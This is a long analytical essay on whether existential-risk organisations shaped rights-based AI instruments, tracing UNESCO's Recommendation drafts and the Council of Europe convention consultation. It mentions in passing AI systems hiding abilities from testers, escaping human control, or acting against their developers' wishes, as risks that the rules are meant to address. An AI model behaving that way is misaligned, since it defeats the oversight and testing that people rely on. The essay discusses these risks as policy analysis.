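# What existential-risk organisations told the drafters of rights-based AI instruments, and what survived in the texts

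## The organisations, the instruments and how influence on a text can be traced

Since 2019 several international bodies have written rules or principles for artificial intelligence (AI) that start from human rights. UNESCO, the Council of Europe, the United Nations and the European Union all asked outsiders for comments while they drafted. Rights groups, companies, bar associations and universities took part, as did a handful of organisations whose main worry was that advanced AI, or some other technology, could end humanity or wreck civilisation beyond repair. Much of what these organisations wrote is public. It is harder to find out whether any of it changed a text, because drafters seldom explain where a phrase came from and many people tend to ask for similar things at about the same time.

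An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably bad and irreversible outcome for humanity. The University of Cambridge's donor page *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* defines it more narrowly, as a risk that threatens the existence of the entire species. That definition would exclude a permanent collapse with some survivors. Catastrophic risk is a wider category that includes any harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but probably not an existential one, since the survivors could rebuild.

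Politicians use "existential" more loosely. In September 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Few people expect inequality to cause human extinction, so the word "existential" in a UN document is weak evidence that its drafter had extinction in mind.

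The precautionary principle is the rule that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's environment conference in 1992. Diplomats have therefore had a stock phrase for such damage for more than thirty years and did not need people worried about AI to supply one.

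### Five organisations

An existential-risk organisation is one whose stated mission includes reducing the risk of human extinction or irreversible civilisational collapse. The five organisations below fit that definition to quite different degrees.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, is the clearest case. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started it in 2012, and its *About us* page lists its first aim as reducing the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse". CSER is still active, as part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, and AI is only one of its subjects. Rees told Physics Today (2026) that his worst nightmare is an engineered pandemic or a breakdown of the world's electricity and internet networks.

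The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, does advocacy, makes grants and organises meetings. Its mission statement, *Our mission*, includes reducing "large-scale harm and existential risk" from the misuse of powerful technology. FLI currently opposes developing AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity, including concentration of power, and believes that companies are building the most advanced systems unsafely and without accountability.

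The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is based in Geneva and works on the UN. According to its profile on Digital Watch, an online observatory of digital policy, it was founded in 2021 to help the multilateral system reduce global catastrophic risks and narrowed its focus to AI in 2023. It trains diplomats and comments on drafts, and it wrote what the profile calls the first UN report on existential risk and rapid technological change.

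The Future Society fits less easily into this group than the others. Its *Press room* gives its mission in one line, "to align AI through better governance", which does not mention extinction. The organisation now concentrates on severe cross-border risks, and its *International AI governance* lists loss of human control over AI systems alongside cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and dangers to children. Its older projects were broader still, including responsible AI in a French bank's African branches, contact tracing during the pandemic, and a workshop on AI and education for UNESCO's Recommendation. Its comments therefore cannot be assumed to be about existential risk, and each has to be judged by its content.

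The Global Priorities Institute is included here because of one entry in its list of publications, a 2024 submission on the interim report of the UN's advisory body on AI. The institute opened at the University of Oxford in 2018 to study philosophical, economic and psychological questions about how to do the most good, and closed at the end of July 2025. Existential risk was one of many themes in its output, alongside animal welfare and effective giving, though its funder Open Philanthropy classified two grants to it, worth about £2.4 million together, under global catastrophic risks.

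### The instruments

A rights-based instrument is a treaty, recommendation, compact or law that uses human rights as the main basis and standard for its rules on AI. The clearest example is the convention of the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union. The Council says the treaty aims to make everything done in the life cycle of an AI system fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

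Other texts are less clearly rights-based instruments. The EU's AI Act is built like a product-safety law, with fundamental rights among the things it protects. Canada's bill was mainly about harm to individuals and biased output. The report of the UN's advisory body is not strictly an instrument, but the UN consulted on it in the same way, and its proposals fed into the later talks on a scientific panel.

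| Body | Instrument | Consultation or negotiation | Adoption | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe | Framework Convention on AI and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law | Preparatory committee 2019–2021; negotiation April 2022 to March 2024 | 17 May 2024 | Treaty; binds those that ratify it |
| European Union | AI Act | 2020 on a policy paper, 2021 on the proposal | June 2024 | Binding law, directly applicable to companies |
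| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (bill) | Committee hearings 2023–2024 | Never; lapsed January 2025 | None |
| UNESCO | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 2020 on an expert draft | November 2021 | Not binding; states report on what they do |
| UN General Assembly | Global Digital Compact | 2023–2024 | September 2024 | Political commitment |
| UN General Assembly | Resolution on a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI | 2025 | August 2025 | Not binding on national law, but sets up two UN processes |
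| UN advisory body on AI | *Governing AI for Humanity* | Early 2024 on the interim report | September 2024 | Advice |

Even the treaty in the top row binds only those that join it. SUD.UA's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*, a report on a Ukrainian legal news site, said that the European Parliament had voted for EU accession to the convention by 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, and that the Council of the EU still had to give final approval.

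Legal force also affects how hard governments fight over words. A state risks nothing by accepting a sentence about extinction in a report it can shelve, but the same sentence in a treaty might one day be cited in court, so each negotiating government has a reason to cut it or make it vaguer. Explicit mentions of extinction are therefore likely to be more common towards the bottom of the table, regardless of what the organisations wrote or how well they argued.

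### How an outsider reaches a text

A consultation is a drafting body's formal invitation to outsiders to comment, in writing or at meetings. Its form determines who summarises their comments and who can discard them.

A questionnaire leaves the most control with the drafting body. Its secretariat picks the questions, then counts and condenses the answers, often before any negotiator has looked at them. An organisation can raise a concern that no question covers only in a free-text box. The secretariat can then leave that concern out of the summary, and the respondent may never find out.

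Comments on a draft can be more precise, because the organisation can propose exact wording for a specific passage. The Simon Institute responded to successive versions of the Global Digital Compact during 2024, and The Future Society commented on a draft of the General Assembly's AI resolution of March 2024. In UN negotiations, the diplomats whom the General Assembly's president appoints to run the talks usually review such comments, with help from UN staff. They can drop a proposal between drafts without giving reasons. If they keep it, any state can still object to it during the talks.

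An observer is an organisation that a committee admits to its meetings with the right to comment but not to vote. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* describes how this worked at the Council of Europe, where the committee's chair wrote the drafts with the secretariat's help and each member state had one vote. The list of observers included The Future Society and about twenty other outside bodies, among them Human Rights Watch, the International Chamber of Commerce and several lawyers' associations. The Council of Europe counts 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry who took part. An observer can speak to the committee directly instead of relying on someone else's summary, but the chair can leave its words out of the next draft, and the states can vote them down afterwards.

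Outsiders get closest to the drafting by joining an expert body. Its members write the first draft or the whole report, so they can insert a sentence themselves and defend it to colleagues. Tallinn, who co-founded CSER, sat on the UN's advisory body on AI. But members of such bodies usually serve in a personal capacity, so it is hard to tell whether a sentence came from an organisation or from one persuasive person. Other members can delete the sentence, and so can governments if the text is a draft for them.

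Drafting bodies sometimes give outside organisations a formal role. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was "co-champion" for AI in the follow-up to the UN Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, alongside Finland, France and several UN bodies. FLI's *Global AI governance at the UN* records that the co-champions recommended an advisory body on global AI cooperation. An outside co-champion helps write the summary, but its partners can veto it, and the Secretary-General's office decides what to do with the result. The Future Society had more control over a summary when it ran the official consultation of 10,000 citizens and more than 200 experts for France's 2025 AI summit. It wrote the report on their answers but could not oblige the summit's governments to follow it, and it later published its own assessment of whether they had.

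Parliamentary evidence is the best documented. Committees in Britain and Canada publish most of what witnesses send and say. Committee staff draft a report from this evidence, and the members settle the wording. The evidence reaches a statute only if a minister or member of parliament turns it into an amendment, which carries that politician's name, and a majority votes for it.

### Testing a claim of influence

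Political scientists who study lobbying have two standard methods for identifying influence. Preference attainment compares what a group asked for with what it got, while process tracing reconstructs the steps by which a request came to affect a decision. Preference attainment is easy but unreliable, because a group that asks for something popular will look powerful even if it had little influence. Process tracing needs records that negotiators often don't keep or publish. A workable test for AI texts uses preference attainment to find possible cases of influence, then process tracing to check them as far as the records allow.

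The first step is to classify what is in the adopted text. An explicit trace is wording that names extinction, catastrophe, loss of human control or an equivalent. A functional trace is wording that would cover catastrophic risk without naming it, such as a duty that grows with the severity of the possible harm. The Council of Europe's convention has something similar. Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη* reported that states must scale their measures to how grave and how probable a harm is. An institutional trace is a body or procedure that the text creates and that existential-risk organisations had asked for. If the text has none of these, the trace is absent.

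"Absent" can describe three situations. An organisation may have sent a submission that nothing in the text resembles, which is a finding about that submission. It may never have sent one, in which case the drafters ignored nothing. Or no public record of a submission may have turned up, in which case neither conclusion is safe. The third situation is plausible, since Digital Watch's profile of the Simon Institute mentions that the institute also supports policy actors privately, and private advice can change a text without leaving a public record.

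The first thing to check about a trace is its timing. Wording that was already in the first draft before the organisation made its submission cannot have come from that submission, although it might have come from an earlier conversation. This check requires dated drafts. The Council of Europe published versions of its convention in February, July and December 2023 and completed the text in March 2024, so a reader can narrow down when a phrase was added. Where a body publishes only the first and last versions, a phrase may have been added at any point over many months, and dozens of people may have contributed to it.

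Distinctive content is also evidence of influence. If a submission contains an unusual definition or a specific, unusual procedure, and the same thing appears in the adopted text, coincidence is unlikely. Shared words such as "safe", "trustworthy" or "severe" are almost no evidence, because everyone uses them.

An organisation's influence is also harder to trace when others make similar requests. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published on 21 September 2026, is an appeal by governments about the most capable AI models. It asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. These requests are close to what existential-risk organisations want, and The Future Society's *Research and insights* carries five recommendations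 for putting the appeal into practice. By The Future Society's count, thirty countries and the European Union have endorsed the appeal. If a later UN text provides for such an institution, governments with votes will have asked for it openly, and the organisations' separate contribution will be very hard to isolate. They may have persuaded the governments in the first place, but showing that would take separate evidence.

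A clause on grave or lasting harm could as easily have come from a rights group such as AlgorithmWatch as from an existential-risk organisation. AlgorithmWatch was on the same list of Council of Europe observers as The Future Society. In its *Position Paper*, it objects to the outsized attention that superintelligence gets in debates on AI, but writes that it takes long-term risks seriously.

The last question is whether the drafters acknowledged the source. A secretariat's summary that names the organisation is good evidence, and so is a negotiator's public account. The organisation's own word is much weaker evidence. The Future Society announced that its feedback was "reflected" in the General Assembly's resolution, which could mean that the drafters copied a sentence or only that the two documents agree. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk*, a page in a collection on the university's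 impact, makes the larger claim that CSER's work led governments, policymakers and AI businesses around the world to introduce measures against existential risk. That may be true, but universities and charities have reason to impress funders, so such claims should count as leads to follow up.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a UN body publishes a first draft on AI that has no passage on grave harm. In March an existential-risk organisation asks the body to add a duty to prevent "irreversible harm to humanity". The second draft, published in June, has a new clause: "States should take particular care where an AI system may cause irreversible harm."

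The submission may have influenced this clause, but the evidence is inconclusive. The trace is functional, since extinction is the most irreversible harm there is, and the clause came in after the submission. However, the clause omits the words "to humanity", so it also covers a wrongful deportation, a prisoner's death or the loss of a language. The remaining phrase was already familiar from other fields. The Rio Declaration used "irreversible" in 1992, and the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011 tell companies to judge severity partly by whether a harm can be remedied. A disability group, a climate ministry and a human-rights lawyer might each have asked for the clause in the same month without thinking of extinction. If the secretariat's summary records only that "several stakeholders" wanted more attention to severity, readers cannot tell whether the submission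 tipped the balance or repeated what others had already requested.

Some made-up numbers show how little the clause proves. Say drafters take up one outside comment in ten. When they take up a comment on irreversible harm, a phrase of this kind reaches the text eight times in ten; when they ignore the comment, the phrase gets there anyway five times in ten, thanks to Rio and all the other letters. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that they took up this organisation's comment is

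(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.15.

Finding the phrase has moved the estimate from 10% to about 15%.

Suppose the organisation had instead asked for something unusual, such as a duty to notify other states within a day when an AI system has hidden an ability from its testers. States would resist that, so it might survive only three times in ten even if the drafters liked it. Without the submission, it would appear in perhaps one text in a hundred. If it does appear, the same calculation gives about 77%.

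Wording in the drafters' own language is the most likely to survive a negotiation and the hardest to trace to whoever proposed it. An organisation that wants results still has good reason to use it. The Simon Institute's review of its first year, written for the effective altruism community, described its task as "longtermist engagement with the UN system". Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. The Institute's profile on Digital Watch, a site for people who follow digital policy, refers to "frontier AI diplomacy" and progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals. If its proposals to diplomats use the second vocabulary, they have a better chance of getting into a text, but hardly anyone will be able to show afterwards that they came from the Simon Institute.

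## UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI: comments on an expert draft

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, spent two years on its Recommendation. Experts wrote a draft, the public commented on it, the experts revised it, and governments then negotiated the final wording. The experts' first version included a phrase about catastrophic harms, but they removed it after the public consultation and the governments did not restore it. Wording on irreversible and life-and-death decisions was added later and survived, but it probably came more from debates about weapons, medicine and individual rights than from concern about extinction.

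### The experts' first version

In 2019 COMEST, UNESCO's standing commission on the ethics of science and technology, produced a preliminary study of AI ethics. That November UNESCO's General Conference discussed the study and decided to draw up a recommendation. UNESCO's *Toward a draft text of a recommendation on the ethics* (2020), a working document for the drafters, summarises the study. COMEST focused mainly on UNESCO's own fields of education, science, culture and communication, but also covered peace, gender, Africa and the environment. Under peace, the summary includes the advice that AI "should never operate out of human control". COMEST was more likely thinking of weapons than of existential risk, since the same sentence suggests using AI to understand what drives conflict, though an existential-risk organisation could have given the same advice.

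In March 2020 UNESCO's Director-General appointed 24 experts to write the draft. They were free to choose its content and structure, although governments would agree the final text. The working document gave them material to start from, including fifteen principles on which a UN round table on digital cooperation had found provisional agreement, among them safety and human control. FLI had a formal role in the UN's work on digital cooperation, so it may have influenced that list, but many others were also asking for safe AI under human control.

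The experts met online because of the pandemic and finished in early May. In paragraph 40 of UNESCO's *First version of a draft text of a recommendation on the ethics* (2020), they called for continuous support for research on the safety and security risks of different ways to build "long-term AI", "to avoid catastrophic harms". They did not define long-term AI, but presumably meant future systems much more capable than those of 2020.

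If this phrase had reached the adopted text, it would have shown explicit concern about catastrophe. It could not have come from the public consultation, which opened only in June. One of the experts may have proposed it, or the group may have adapted it from an existing set of principles. The preamble names several such sets, including those of the engineers' association IEEE, the World Economic Forum and the trade-union federation UNI Global Union. It does not name FLI's Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which mention catastrophic and existential risks. But the list gives only examples, so the experts may still have read FLI's principles.

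### The consultation of summer 2020

UNESCO collected comments from June to August 2020. The cover of the revised text, UNESCO's *First draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), lists more than 800 online responses, more than 500 participants in regional meetings, about 500 participants in workshops run by partner organisations, and more than 50,000 comments in total. The experts began revising in August, and the new draft is dated 7 September. An equal share of the comments would have been over 2,000 per expert in about five weeks, so UNESCO's staff presumably sorted and condensed them first.

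The cover gives totals but no names, and the public record does not otherwise show whether FLI, CSER or the Global Priorities Institute sent comments. The Simon Institute cannot have sent any, because it did not exist until 2021.

The Future Society contributed through its workshop on AI and education, which was probably one of the workshops run by partners. Given the workshop's subject, any effect it had is more likely to be in the Recommendation's chapter on education than in the passages on safety, and there is little reason to think the participants discussed extinction.

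Rights groups' positions are easier to trace where the groups published their own comments, as Global Partners Digital (GPD), which works on human rights online, did in August. GPD (2020) asked UNESCO to remove terms with no clear international definition, such as "fairness", "moral values" and "quality of life", and to add a principle that AI must respect human rights. It also asked for teaching about AI's effects on human rights, a way for individuals to challenge AI decisions, remedies from companies in line with the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and a human-rights condition on state research grants.

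The September draft met some of these requests. The experts cut "moral values" from the preamble, added that learning about AI should include learning about human rights, and provided for a remedy against unfair algorithmic decisions. They kept "fairness" and "quality of life", and did not add the separate principle or the condition on research grants. The changes that matched GPD's requests prove little about its own influence, because other rights groups would naturally have asked for the same things. Another sign that rights advocates were influencing the draft is that the preamble's list of outside initiatives now included the Toronto Declaration, a statement on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning.

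Nothing in GPD's summary concerns catastrophic risk, so it does not help to explain why paragraph 40 changed.

### How the wording changed

In September the experts moved the passage on safety research from the principles to paragraph 64, in the chapter on governance. They kept the call for research into safety and security risks but cut "long-term AI" and "catastrophic harms". They also added two older passages about transparency to the paragraph. One had asked for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of transparency", and the experts extended it to cover safety. This was a reasonable exchange for someone worried about advanced AI, since a standard that systems can be tested against is more useful than a mention of catastrophe. UNESCO gave no reason for the cut. A commenter may have objected to the wording, or the experts may have shortened the passage when they combined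 it with the others.

The revised draft then went to governments for written comments. They negotiated the text in 2021, and UNESCO's *Draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is the version they had reached on 25 June. The General Conference adopted the final text, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), on 23 November. The table gives paragraph numbers in the four versions.

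| Wording | First version, May 2020 | Revised draft, September 2020 | Governments' text, June 2021 | Adopted text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research to avoid "catastrophic harms" from "long-term AI" | 40 | Research stays in 64; both phrases cut | 64, as in September | 64, as in September |
| AI's effect "in the long term" on people's sense of themselves | 1(b) | 2(c) | 2(c) | 2(c) |
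| "Existential", about the environment | None | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Human decision to "cede control" to AI | 28 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Life-and-death decisions | None | 26 | 26 and 36 | 26 and 36 |
| "Irreversible" | None | None | 26 | 26 |
| Precaution | None | 18 | 18 and 86 | 18 and 86 |

Neither of the experts' drafts contains the words "extinction" or "superintelligence", and the governments did not add them to the chapters on values, principles or governance.

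Some of the words in the table are misleading out of context. Paragraph 17 describes the environment as an "existential necessity" for humanity, meaning that people need a habitable planet before they can enjoy the benefits of AI. The phrase comes from the April 2020 working document, which used it in pointing out that most lists of AI principles neglected the environment. Paragraph 2(c) is about dignity and identity, and raises the possibility that AI might one day challenge people's belief that experience and agency are special to humans. In May the experts added that this was "not yet the case", but they had removed the phrase by September.

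The September draft also listed safeguarding the interests of "present and future generations" as an aim. Longtermists would agree with that, but UNESCO had adopted a declaration on responsibilities towards future generations in 1997, and the working document already contained an instruction for the experts to consider them.

The governments removed a proposal for an international legal framework to encourage cooperation on AI, a change that existential-risk organisations had reason to regret. In May the experts had suggested that states "consider" such a framework, and in September they strengthened this to say that states "should develop and implement" one. By June 2021 the governments had deleted the paragraph and added that states would apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". The framework could have led to an institution that reflected these organisations' concerns, although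 the experts had said almost nothing about what it would do. The adopted text instead has tools for assessing ethical impact and national readiness, and encourages a network of AI ethics officers. These are useful for identifying a biased benefits system, but they were not designed to detect an AI system that is escaping human control.

### What the clauses on grave decisions require

Paragraph 26 comes under the principle of proportionality and doing no harm. It applies where people understand a decision to have an impact that is "irreversible or difficult to reverse", or where the decision may be one of life and death. In those cases "final human determination should apply". An AI system could still advise a hospital on whether to withdraw a patient's treatment, for example, but a person should decide.

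Paragraph 36 adds that, "as a rule", life-and-death decisions "should not be ceded to AI systems". The qualification allows exceptions, which paragraph 26 does not mention. A government that wanted an automatic missile-defence system could cite the softer wording.

Both clauses are functional traces because they would cover some catastrophes. For example, a state that let an AI system launch nuclear weapons without human approval would plainly go against them.

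The two clauses fit the main worries about advanced AI much less well, because they deal with who makes a decision, not how dangerous it is. Someone who uses AI to design a pathogen has made the final determination, and so has a company director who releases a model after ignoring its test results. If the danger is that an AI system will act against its developers' wishes, a rule that humans should decide only states the goal. Developers would also need to check whether the system will obey the rule, which neither clause requires. The passages on testable safety standards and on research in paragraph 64 are closer to that problem.

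Paragraph 25 sets out a broader duty. Where any harm to people, communities or society at large may occur, those responsible should assess the risk and take measures to prevent the harm. Extinction would count as harm to society at large, but so would many lesser harms, and the paragraph does not call for more care as the possible harm gets worse.

The precautionary principle appears in its strongest form in paragraph 86. States should require evidence that an AI application will have its intended effect, or that its safeguards can justify its use. If nobody can supply that evidence, "the precautionary principle must be favoured". Read alone, this would require developers of powerful AI to show that their safeguards were good enough before going ahead. But the paragraph is in the chapter on the environment, and the surrounding sentences are about AI methods that use too much data or energy.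 A lawyer could argue for the wider reading, but the paragraph's placement suggests that the governments had the environmental one in mind.

### Where the wording could have come from

The sentence on life-and-death decisions first appeared in September 2020, after the public consultation, so a commenter could have suggested it. The word "irreversible" was added between September 2020 and June 2021, when the text was with the governments, so it most likely came from a government's comment or a compromise in negotiations. An outside organisation could still have persuaded a friendly government to propose the word, but its reply to the summer consultation would not have been enough by itself.

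The debate over autonomous weapons is an obvious source for the life-and-death wording. Diplomats in Geneva had been discussing these weapons for years, and the campaigners' demand that machines should not decide who lives and who dies was already familiar. The September draft listed "weaponization" among the ethical issues that AI raises. By June 2021 the governments had replaced it with "dual use", the term for technology with both civilian and military applications, and had added the aim of encouraging peaceful uses of AI. FLI had also campaigned against autonomous weapons, so even if it helped bring the life-and-death wording into the text, it could have done so as part of that campaign, without mentioning extinction.

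The provision on medicine is an equally plausible case. It was new in the same September draft and applied the rule in paragraph 26 to diagnosis and treatment, where humans should take the final decision. The governments later strengthened the wording so that humans should "always" take it.

The June 2021 text itself contains a good clue to the meaning of "irreversible". Paragraph 40 now included a duty to explain AI decisions that affect a user in a way that is "not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk". The harm there is clearly to an individual, such as someone who has lost a benefit or a job. In paragraph 26, the sentence that now contains "irreversible" is immediately followed by another addition, which says that "in particular" AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, both standard concerns of rights groups. The governments seem to have been thinking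 about decisions that people cannot get undone, rather than the end of humanity.

The evidence that existential-risk organisations influenced these clauses is therefore very weak. The wording is not distinctive, other people had good reasons to ask for it, and UNESCO credited nobody. The best place to find out who proposed "irreversible" would be the comments that governments submitted after September 2020. If a government explained why it wanted the word, the explanation might show whether anyone had a catastrophe in mind.

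## The Council of Europe's AI convention: a questionnaire and observer seats

The Council of Europe consulted outsiders before it had a draft, earlier in the process than UNESCO did. Its preparatory committee, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), considered what a legal framework should contain and ran a public questionnaire in 2021, which CSER answered. A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) then negotiated the treaty, with outside organisations, including The Future Society, as observers. There is no good evidence that either CSER or The Future Society changed the convention. Some of its clauses could apply to a catastrophic risk, but it exempts most research, national security and defence, where some of the most dangerous systems are likely to be.

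### A questionnaire with fixed answers

In the Council of Europe's *Action Plan for the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021), CAHAI's secretariat planned to ask every respondent the same 50 questions. Most would be closed, and free-text replies would be short because longer ones "could be difficult to process". Respondents had to belong to an institution. The Council of Europe's *Consultation on the elements of a legal framework on AI* explains that the results would go to the group preparing the main elements of the treaty as a non-binding support tool.

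The draft questionnaire of February 2021 already let respondents choose a ban, a moratorium, binding law or self-regulation for AI systems with a high or low impact and a high or low probability of causing it. Because "high" was the top level of impact, a biased sentencing tool and a system that could kill most of humanity would both have counted as high. Respondents could distinguish them only in the free-text boxes.

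The consultation ran from 30 March to 9 May 2021. The Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021) reports 260 answers, including 234 from Europe, 17 from North America and 7 from Asia. Civil society sent 31% of them, governments 28%, academics 20% and companies 19%.

CSER's answer is in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of responses to the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation (A to E)* (2021). The other two volumes, *F to M* and *N to Z* (both 2021), list Microsoft, the Russian nuclear company Rosatom and the municipality of Thebes, but no existential-risk organisation. FLI, The Future Society, the Simon Institute and the Global Priorities Institute are all missing.

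In this case, the four organisations' absence from the compilations probably means they sent nothing. The secretariat had promised to publish every reply, and the compilations run to well over a thousand pages, so it seems unlikely that four replies were left out. Any of the organisations could still have commented through a national consultation, which states were free to hold.

### What CSER asked for

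CSER submitted its form on 8 May, the day before the deadline. The form never mentioned extinction or catastrophe. Asked where AI threatened human rights most, CSER picked justice, law enforcement and border control, and its list of the riskiest applications began with facial recognition for the police. Most of these answers could have come from a rights group. CSER left blank the last question, which invited respondents to raise any other issue.

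CSER raised its concerns about more advanced AI in the questionnaire's smaller boxes. It wanted binding law on the use of AI for hacking and cyberwarfare, and on deep reinforcement learning in infrastructure. (Deep reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for results, so that it finds its own way of getting them.) It warned that existing law was backward-looking and might not adapt to future changes in AI's capabilities. It also proposed that governments build the capacity to measure and track AI development, that developers become able to prove claims about their systems, and that someone watch for "early warning signs" of disruptive progress.

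These proposals would help against an existential risk from AI, but CSER justified them on other grounds. It argued, for example, that early warnings would allow a more democratic debate about the choices society wants to make.

CSER's answers on risk levels were more distinctive. The table compares them with the Council of Europe's totals.

| Impact and probability | CSER's answer | Ban | Moratorium | Binding law | Self-regulation |
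|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High impact, high probability | Moratorium | 28.8% | 10.8% | 51.9% | 5.4% |
| High impact, low probability | Moratorium | 6.9% | 13.5% | 61.2% | 13.5% |
| Low impact, high probability | Self-regulation | 4.2% | 4.6% | 57.7% | 28.5% |

About 40% of respondents wanted a ban or a moratorium when a severe harm was probable, and about 20% when it was improbable. CSER gave the same answer in both cases. It was also more relaxed than most about likely but minor harms, for which it thought self-regulation was enough. One would expect these answers from people who worry about rare disasters, although about 35 respondents chose a moratorium for the improbable case, most of them presumably for other reasons.

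### How the secretariat condensed the answers

The secretariat wrote the draft analysis with Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a professor it had engaged as scientific expert. The draft, dated 17 June, still had to go through CAHAI's outreach group and then the full committee. It has no passage on long-term or catastrophic risk.

CSER never sent the secretariat a warning about extinction, so the secretariat cannot be blamed for cutting one. The secretariat's treatment of CSER's other points is more informative.

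CAHAI's sample definition described AI as techniques for reproducing human cognitive abilities. CSER objected that some systems surpass people or do entirely new things, and suggested a definition based on how well a system performs tasks. The draft analysis reports that several respondents wanted less anthropomorphic language, but the reason it gives is that AI can at most simulate human abilities. Anyone who read only the analysis would have learned that respondents thought the definition made AI sound too impressive. CSER's complaint was closer to the opposite. (The adopted convention uses a definition close to that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which makes no comparison with humans at all.)

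According to the analysis, some respondents mentioned cyber-attack applications, which are already unlawful in practice. That is true of most attacks, but it doesn't help much if the worry is that AI will make them far easier to carry out. Most respondents to the same question wanted to add autonomous weapons to the list of dangers, and the secretariat replied that military uses fall outside the Council of Europe's competence.

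CSER's early-warning proposal may have survived in a weak form. The analysis highlights a request for a platform where the public and experts could spot trends in AI development and anticipate legal and ethical problems. CSER had also linked early warning to public participation, but the analysis attributes the broader demand for participation to "many respondents", so CSER was at most one of them.

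The analysis also makes an argument about severity that weakens the case for addressing catastrophic risk. It accepts that AI errors may have more dramatic effects in healthcare or the environment than in the courts. But it argues that a wrong diagnosis does not directly violate the right to health, while an opaque system that helps send someone to prison does directly violate the right to a fair trial. On this view, whether a right has been directly infringed matters more than how many people are harmed, so an AI accident that cut off a country's electricity and killed thousands of people could rank below a flawed sentencing tool.

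Many respondents complained that the format was too rigid, with too few options and too little space. The secretariat answered that a limited choice forced people to set priorities and made it easier to see where they agreed. It had a point, since 260 essays would have been hard to negotiate from. But the method favours concerns that many people share. The analysis cites almost 200 uses of the word "surveillance" in civil society's answers as a sign of how much the sector cared about it. A concern that one research centre raised in one box would not stand out in such a count.

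### Observers and the closed drafting group

The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* lists the negotiating committee's participants as the Council's member states, 14 other states (including the United States, Canada and Japan), international organisations, companies, and admitted civil-society and research bodies. The committee held ten plenary meetings between April 2022 and March 2024.

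In January 2023 the committee negotiating the convention moved the detailed drafting into a group open only to states that might join the treaty. Press reports at the time said the United States had asked for this because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to outsiders. Observers could still speak in the plenary, but the states had usually agreed on the wording by then, and reopening a compromise is much harder than shaping it. Civil-society organisations objected that the Council was shutting them out of the stage where their comments would have counted most.

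No known statement by The Future Society addresses any clause of the convention, so its influence is unknown. The committee published a list of participants for every plenary and a report of each from the second meeting on. These documents could show how regularly The Future Society attended, but they are less likely to show who persuaded whom. They would not cover informal conversations with friendly delegations, which may have been the best route into the closed group.

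Civil society's public disputes were about the treaty's scope. The December 2023 draft still contained alternative wordings on whether the treaty would cover companies and how far it would exclude national security. In early 2024 a large group of organisations published an open letter asking the negotiators to treat companies and public bodies alike and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. They were concerned about surveillance, policing and border control. Existential-risk organisations had reason to want the same things, because companies build the most capable models and security agencies are likely to be among the first to use them.

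The negotiators gave the campaigners little of what they wanted. They included companies in the convention's scope but let each state decide how to deal with them, and they kept both exemptions.

### What the adopted clauses could reach

The adopted convention does not mention extinction, catastrophe or loss of human control over AI, so it can address catastrophic risk only through provisions that apply to it without naming it. The table covers the clauses in Articles 1, 3 and 16 that determine how far the convention does so.

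| Subject | Adopted rule | Could it reach a catastrophic case? |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies and their contractors | The whole convention applies | Yes, for example an AI system that runs a power grid |
| Other companies | States must address the risks, but may use "other appropriate measures" instead of the convention's own rules | Depends on the state |
| National security | States need not apply the convention, though other international law still binds them | Only if a state chooses to |
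| National defence | Outside the convention | No |
| Research and development | Outside the convention until a system is available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Only if the testing is itself dangerous |
| Risk management | States must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, with testing before first use "where appropriate" | Yes, once the exemptions no longer apply |
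| Severity and probability | States scale their measures to both | Yes, but a state that thinks the probability is tiny can do very little |
| Moratoria and bans | States must assess whether certain uses need one, where they consider those uses incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Yes, but only for uses, and the state decides |

The rows on severity and moratoria seem the most likely to reflect CSER's influence, but the dates count against it. CSER had asked for a moratorium on severe risks and had treated severity as decisive even at low probability. The committee's questionnaire had already combined severity with probability and offered a moratorium as an option in February 2021, more than two months before CSER replied.

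The clause on moratoria is also weaker than what CSER had supported. CSER was answering a question about the "development, deployment and use" of dangerous systems, but the adopted clause covers only certain uses. A state can comply with it by considering a ban and deciding against one.

This difference matters for a model still in the research stage. Suppose a company in a country bound by the convention trains a model and finds in its own tests that the model can design new pathogens. The company has not released the model and runs it only on isolated computers.

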